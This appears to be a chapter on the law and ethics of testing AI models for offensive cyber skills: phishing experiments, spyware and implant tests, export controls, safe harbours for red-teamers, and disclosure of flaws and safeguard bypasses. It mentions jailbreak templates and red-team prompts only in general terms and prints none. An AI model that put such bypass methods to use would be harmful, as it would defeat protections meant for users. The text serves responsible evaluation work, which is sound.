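Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and another country's law may apply if the computer is abroad. The British act also covers people who supply a tool believing someone is likely to use it in an attack. An evaluator who shares a working implant should therefore know who will receive it and why.

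### Data protection

Public information about a person is still personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Researchers who build profiles need a legal basis, such as consent, a public university's research task, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. If they don't collect the data directly from the person, they normally have to inform them within a month. Research can be exempt from this requirement if informing people would seriously impair its aims, but the researchers then have to protect people in other ways.

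Czybik and colleagues worked out their data handling with the data-protection officers, stored the profiles on secured servers and promised to delete them after the study. They describe the officers' approval as a legal requirement, but the GDPR gives such officers an advisory role, so the institution remains responsible even if they approve.

The GDPR has stricter rules for information about political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. A useful profile of an activist almost always includes political opinions. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it may not cover a newspaper's description of their views. Researchers who only need to compare models' writing can avoid most of these problems by inventing the targets. Those who want to know how much a model can find out about real people can recruit volunteers as targets.

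The owner of a phone can agree to a spyware test, but the friends whose messages are on it have not agreed. This is another reason to use the evaluator's own phones with invented messages and photographs.

### Export rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among more than 40 countries to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added to the control list systems for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", a term that covers much of what spyware does. Security researchers objected that the wording could restrict ordinary work on software flaws. In 2017 the members agreed on exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. Each country applies the rules through its own law.

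A list of questions for a chatbot is unlikely to need an export licence, but a program that builds implants and controls them remotely might, even if its author only wants to send it to a colleague abroad. Freely available software is often exempt. This gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish a dangerous tool, because sharing it privately with one foreign expert may involve more paperwork. They should consider the security risk separately from the licence requirement.

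### Terms of use and a safe harbour

Companies that provide language models generally prohibit users from creating malware or phishing messages. A tester who asks for either may lose their account during a study, even if no law forbids the request. Some companies run programmes for approved researchers, such as those Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym, but the company then decides who may test its product.

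In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside testers. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet researchers on a company's behalf.

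The legal safe harbour is a voluntary promise by companies and would not create a new legal immunity. Progress has been piecemeal. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from anti-circumvention law for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because that law does not cover account bans or terms of use. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that other companies can adopt.

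A company worried that criminals would pose as researchers can reduce this risk by requiring testers to register, stay within a stated scope and report what they find. But registration also lets the company exclude its critics, so an independent body should hear appeals.

A company can use a safe harbour to give up its own right to sue. But even a generous safe harbour wouldn't excuse a break-in at another organisation, stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or help phishing recipients whose data a researcher had mishandled.

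### What to publish and what to withhold

A published test should give other researchers enough detail to find its mistakes without giving attackers a working tool. The two university phishing experiments withheld different parts of their work. Czybik and colleagues published their prompts and named their models, but withheld the code that turns an email address into a finished lure. Heiding and colleagues described how their software works but withheld the final prompt, which they had refined through extensive testing.

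Czybik and colleagues argue that withholding their code makes misuse harder. But they also call their workflow "straightforward to implement", and a good programmer or a current coding model could probably rebuild it from the paper. Withholding the code therefore mainly delays unskilled attackers. The researchers offer the code to official security institutions and to academics doing related work, subject to an ethical review and a confidentiality agreement. This allows outside inspection, but the researchers decide who can inspect their own work.

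The click counts in the appendix were enough to check the paper's main result, and to correct the claim that tailoring almost triples the click rate, without the code. Such counts don't help an attacker, so evaluators have little security reason to withhold them.

| Test | Publish | Restrict or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Counts, scoring rules, examples of plain requests | Reliable ways around safeguards, harmful answers |
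| Exploits and implants | Model version, tools, limits, attempts and failures | Working code, details of unfixed flaws |
| Lures | Counts by group, recipients' warning, type of sender | Real people's profiles, finished lures, sending tools |
| Uplift | Group sizes, results, missing participants | Participants' working programs and detailed records |

An evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of a restricted file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent reviewer who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the version used in the test, but must still judge whether the test was sound.

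Young and Moody reviewed thirteen sets of malicious requests. None had restricted access at release or a documented policy for removing material. For five sets, the reviewers found no licence on the pages they checked. They recommend an explicit licence, a named maintainer, a removal policy and clear version numbers. They also suggest that authors consider restricting access to sets whose requests produce complete malicious programs.

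Young and Moody restrict access to their first bank, but they release the labels and the software that combines its four sources, which were already public. Someone could probably use these to rebuild most of the bank, so the restriction does little to keep it from attackers. Young and Moody disclose that their review refers to their own work, which matters because they present their bank as a model for restricted access.

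Authors can publish plain requests and restrict access to working programs and to templates that reliably get around safeguards. An attacker learns almost nothing from a one-sentence request for spyware. The programs and templates are more useful to them, and Young and Moody report that several of the open sets contain one or the other. Authors should also keep some plain requests private, because a model trained on a public set may learn to refuse those exact requests without becoming safer in general.

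### Reporting newly found flaws

If a test finds a zero-day, the testers have a duty to the people who use the affected software. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Many researchers allow about 90 days. A shorter deadline may be necessary if attackers are already using the flaw, because users who know about it can at least turn off the affected feature.

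Before the test begins, evaluators should decide who will handle reports of flaws. A person should confirm each flaw, check whether someone has already reported it, and send the maker the smallest example that demonstrates it. The maker usually doesn't need a complete exploit chain. Evaluators should keep the exploit on an isolated system and delete it once it is no longer needed for the test or the repair.

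Models can find flaws faster than people can process the reports. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber helped exploit 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. If a maintainer needed four hours to check and repair each one, the work would take 2,352 hours, or about 59 full-time weeks. Sending volunteers hundreds of unchecked reports at once could delay urgent repairs, so evaluators can help by reporting the most dangerous flaws first and proposing tested fixes.

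Disclosing a flaw also conflicts with the need for test tasks that models haven't seen in training. An evaluator who keeps an unfixed flaw secret for that purpose leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. The evaluator should report the flaw at once and use it as a task only until the details become public. A government evaluator has a further conflict, since an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret for its own operations.

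Weaknesses in a model's safeguards need reporting too. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave their prompts and methods to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so that the companies could strengthen their filters. A company can update a hosted model for all its users at once, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish a weakness in an open-weight model may therefore protect nobody, unless the companies that host the model can add filters in the meantime.
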